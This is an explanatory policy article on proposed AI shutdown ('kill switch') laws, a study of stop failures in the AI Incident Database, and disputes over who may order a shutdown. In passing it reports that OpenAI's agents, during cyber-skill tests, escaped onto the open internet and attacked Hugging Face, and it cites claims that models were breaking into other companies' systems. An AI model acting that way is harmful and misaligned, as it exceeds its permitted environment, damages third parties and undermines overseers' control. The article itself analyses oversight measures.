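The last definition is very broad. Its examples involve serious matters, such as critical infrastructure or a system that gains access to its own weights, but read literally it could include a shopping agent that buys the wrong brand. The power to issue orders is narrower in one respect than the sponsors' summary suggests. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes orders against systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill allows orders only after an incident has occurred, even if it harmed no one.

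Under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which began during OpenAI's tests of its agents' cyber skills. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached the open internet, and the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the test was still structured.

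The company would have to confirm to the department that it had carried out an order, and the department would verify this through an audit, operational data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records and notify users as far as practicable. Violating the rules on emergency orders could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The bill would not require a shutdown drill beforehand, so the first full test of a company's shutdown procedure could be a real emergency. The bill also has no rule on when a company may restart the system.

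### The Senate bill and the California order

Republican Senator John Kennedy wants every company that sells an advanced AI model in the United States to install a kill switch. His AI Emergency Button Act would let the companies decide whether to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This is the sharpest difference from the House bill, which would let the government order a shutdown against a company's wishes. In the remarks Anews reports, Kennedy did not say who would check that the switch works.

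California is moving more slowly. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that calls for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most capable models, known as frontier models. According to the Financial Express, the order says an independent party should continually verify that these mechanisms work. That would be a stronger check than any in the House bill, because an inspector could find a fault before anyone needed to shut a model down. Five days later, Newsom's office named four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

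| | Who would stop the system | On whose order | How anyone would check | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company that runs it | The Secretary of Homeland Security, or the company itself | Government review after an order | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company that develops it | The company's own | Not described in Kennedy's reported remarks | Fast track blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026 |
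| California executive order | Left to the recommendations | Left to the recommendations | Continual independent verification | Advisers named on 23 September 2026 |

Senator Rand Paul's objection stopped the Senate from passing Kennedy's bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, but the Senate could still pass it through the ordinary procedure. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* therefore overstates the result when it describes the bill as "officially killed". In August, Rep. Ted Lieu said in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that Congress should pass his own bill in 2026. But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House was about to leave for a break until after the November elections.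 Neither bill had become law by early October, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

WLRN also describes two other proposals. The Frontier Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", so the government could act before an incident. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways for organisations to find, track and control agents. A firm whose staff use email assistants would find these methods more useful than a switch for the model that all the assistants run on.

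### What the incident record shows

In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, tried to find out what had been missing when people failed to stop a harmful AI system. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents, then classified the other 1,400. He excluded 187 of those because AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

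Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded every incident for what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez had fixed rules for resolving their disagreements and personally decided disputed cases involving agents or physical harm.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. In 340 of these, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. The other 632, or 52% of all the incidents, had no usable stop. The Financial Express gives that figure as 80% because it includes the 340. In the 241 incidents where something did stop the system, it was usually a decision by a company, an agency or a court. Only 32 were stopped by a technical cutoff inside the system.

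The 80% is not a failure rate for stop controls either, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevented harm is unlikely to appear in it. The coding rules also don't count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete. For example, a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one running into a child, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop.

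#### Testing the claim about legal authority

Perez concludes that legal authority was missing more often than technology. In 506 of the 632 incidents without a usable stop, the technical means existed, but nobody had the authority to use them or to make others use them. In the other 126, the technology did not yet exist. The proportions depend heavily on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
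|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

One coding rule explains part of the result. Perez classed deepfakes and other fabricated media spread through platforms as legal gaps, because no law required their removal across borders. His rules also acknowledge that platforms cannot reliably screen out such content in advance, and someone who gives that more weight would call many of the same cases technical. If x of the 506 cases change category, the legal share becomes

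(506 − x) / 632,

which falls below one half when x reaches 191. The informational group alone contains 236 legal cases, so a different rule for fabricated media could conceivably reverse the overall finding. Perez does not report how many cases the rule decided.

The coders' agreement is another weakness. They agreed on feasibility in 60% of incidents. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

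where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.32, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement. For the choice between a legal and a technical gap, no agreement figure exists, because Perez's procedure recorded it only after resolving disagreements. He also rechecked 24 deliberately difficult cases on which both models had agreed, and changed five.

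Perez acknowledges that his figures contradict the claim for agents. Of 35 incidents in which an agentic system lacked a usable stop, 30 had a technical gap. Those 30 involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. The six software cases are too few to show what email or coding agents usually lack, but nothing in them suggests that new legal authority would have been enough.

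The study therefore reasonably supports a narrower claim, that much harm from deepfakes, biased scoring and similar systems continues because nobody has a clear duty or power to end it. It also found 340 incidents in which somebody had the means or the power to stop the harm but didn't use it. These people may have lacked a reason to act or a rule about when to do so.

### Who may order a shutdown

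In June 2026, the US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. The government published no specific national-security finding. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It then trained a filter against the weakness that had worried the government and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. According to The Law of Stop, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

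The technical stop worked, and the dispute was about who should decide and on what evidence. Lieu argues that the episode supports his bill because the government had to improvise with a trade rule that had no defined thresholds or milder options. His bill would supply both, though its thresholds are debatable. Perez's survey of 40 AI governance instruments suggests that such gaps are common. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to resume.

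The critics' main worry is misuse. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use the bill quickly against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to use it wrongly. Companies might also treat the legal minimum as a "false baseline of safety" and stop competing to do better. To limit misuse, the bill requires orders to be proportionate and lets companies challenge them. However, asking the department to reconsider does not suspend an order. A company has 48 hours to ask and the department has five days to answer, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department has to respond, though the company could go to court in the meantime.

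Reason also reports criticism that the bill is a hasty reaction to a single incident. This is doubtful, because the printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

A federal order would not settle who decides to shut off an AI system inside an ordinary firm. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should do it when the AI is part of office software. Both may need that ability, because the customer can revoke one agent's access to the company's email, but only the vendor can withdraw a faulty model from all customers at once.

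### Services that depend on the model

Shutting down a model also cuts off people who are using it safely. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and IT Brew raises the same concern about critical services. The House bill's revenue and computing thresholds would exempt most small medical programs, but a program that runs on a large company's model could still be affected.

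Supporters can point to the bill's milder measures and to its requirement that the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure. An order to suspend one account, for example, would leave the hospital's software running. But a backup helps only if the hospital has tested it, and an earlier version of the same model may share the fault that prompted the order. Perez therefore recommends planning both for a stop that fails and for the harm a stop can cause, with fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

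### Copies outside the developer's reach

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but not a copy that someone else has downloaded. The House bill covers companies that offer a model as a service, and a company that only publishes the weights may fall outside it. The department would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions, but a new definition would not give developers control over existing copies. Lieu's argument for urgency is based on closed models, whose developers keep the weights. He said in August that these models were already breaking into other companies' systems. A duty on the developer makes sense for closed models as long as nobody has stolen a copy.

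Courts and agencies have some experience with ordering companies to delete copies. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures without proper consent. The agency relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, because an outsider cannot easily confirm that every copy is gone. Further training can also make a model derived from a copy hard to recognise.

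Perez proposes an emergency power over infrastructure that would let the authorities order a cloud provider to stop running a dangerous system, even if its developer had lost control of it. This power would not reach a copy on a private computer. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He recommends that organisations control their own agents and keep other people's agents out of their systems.
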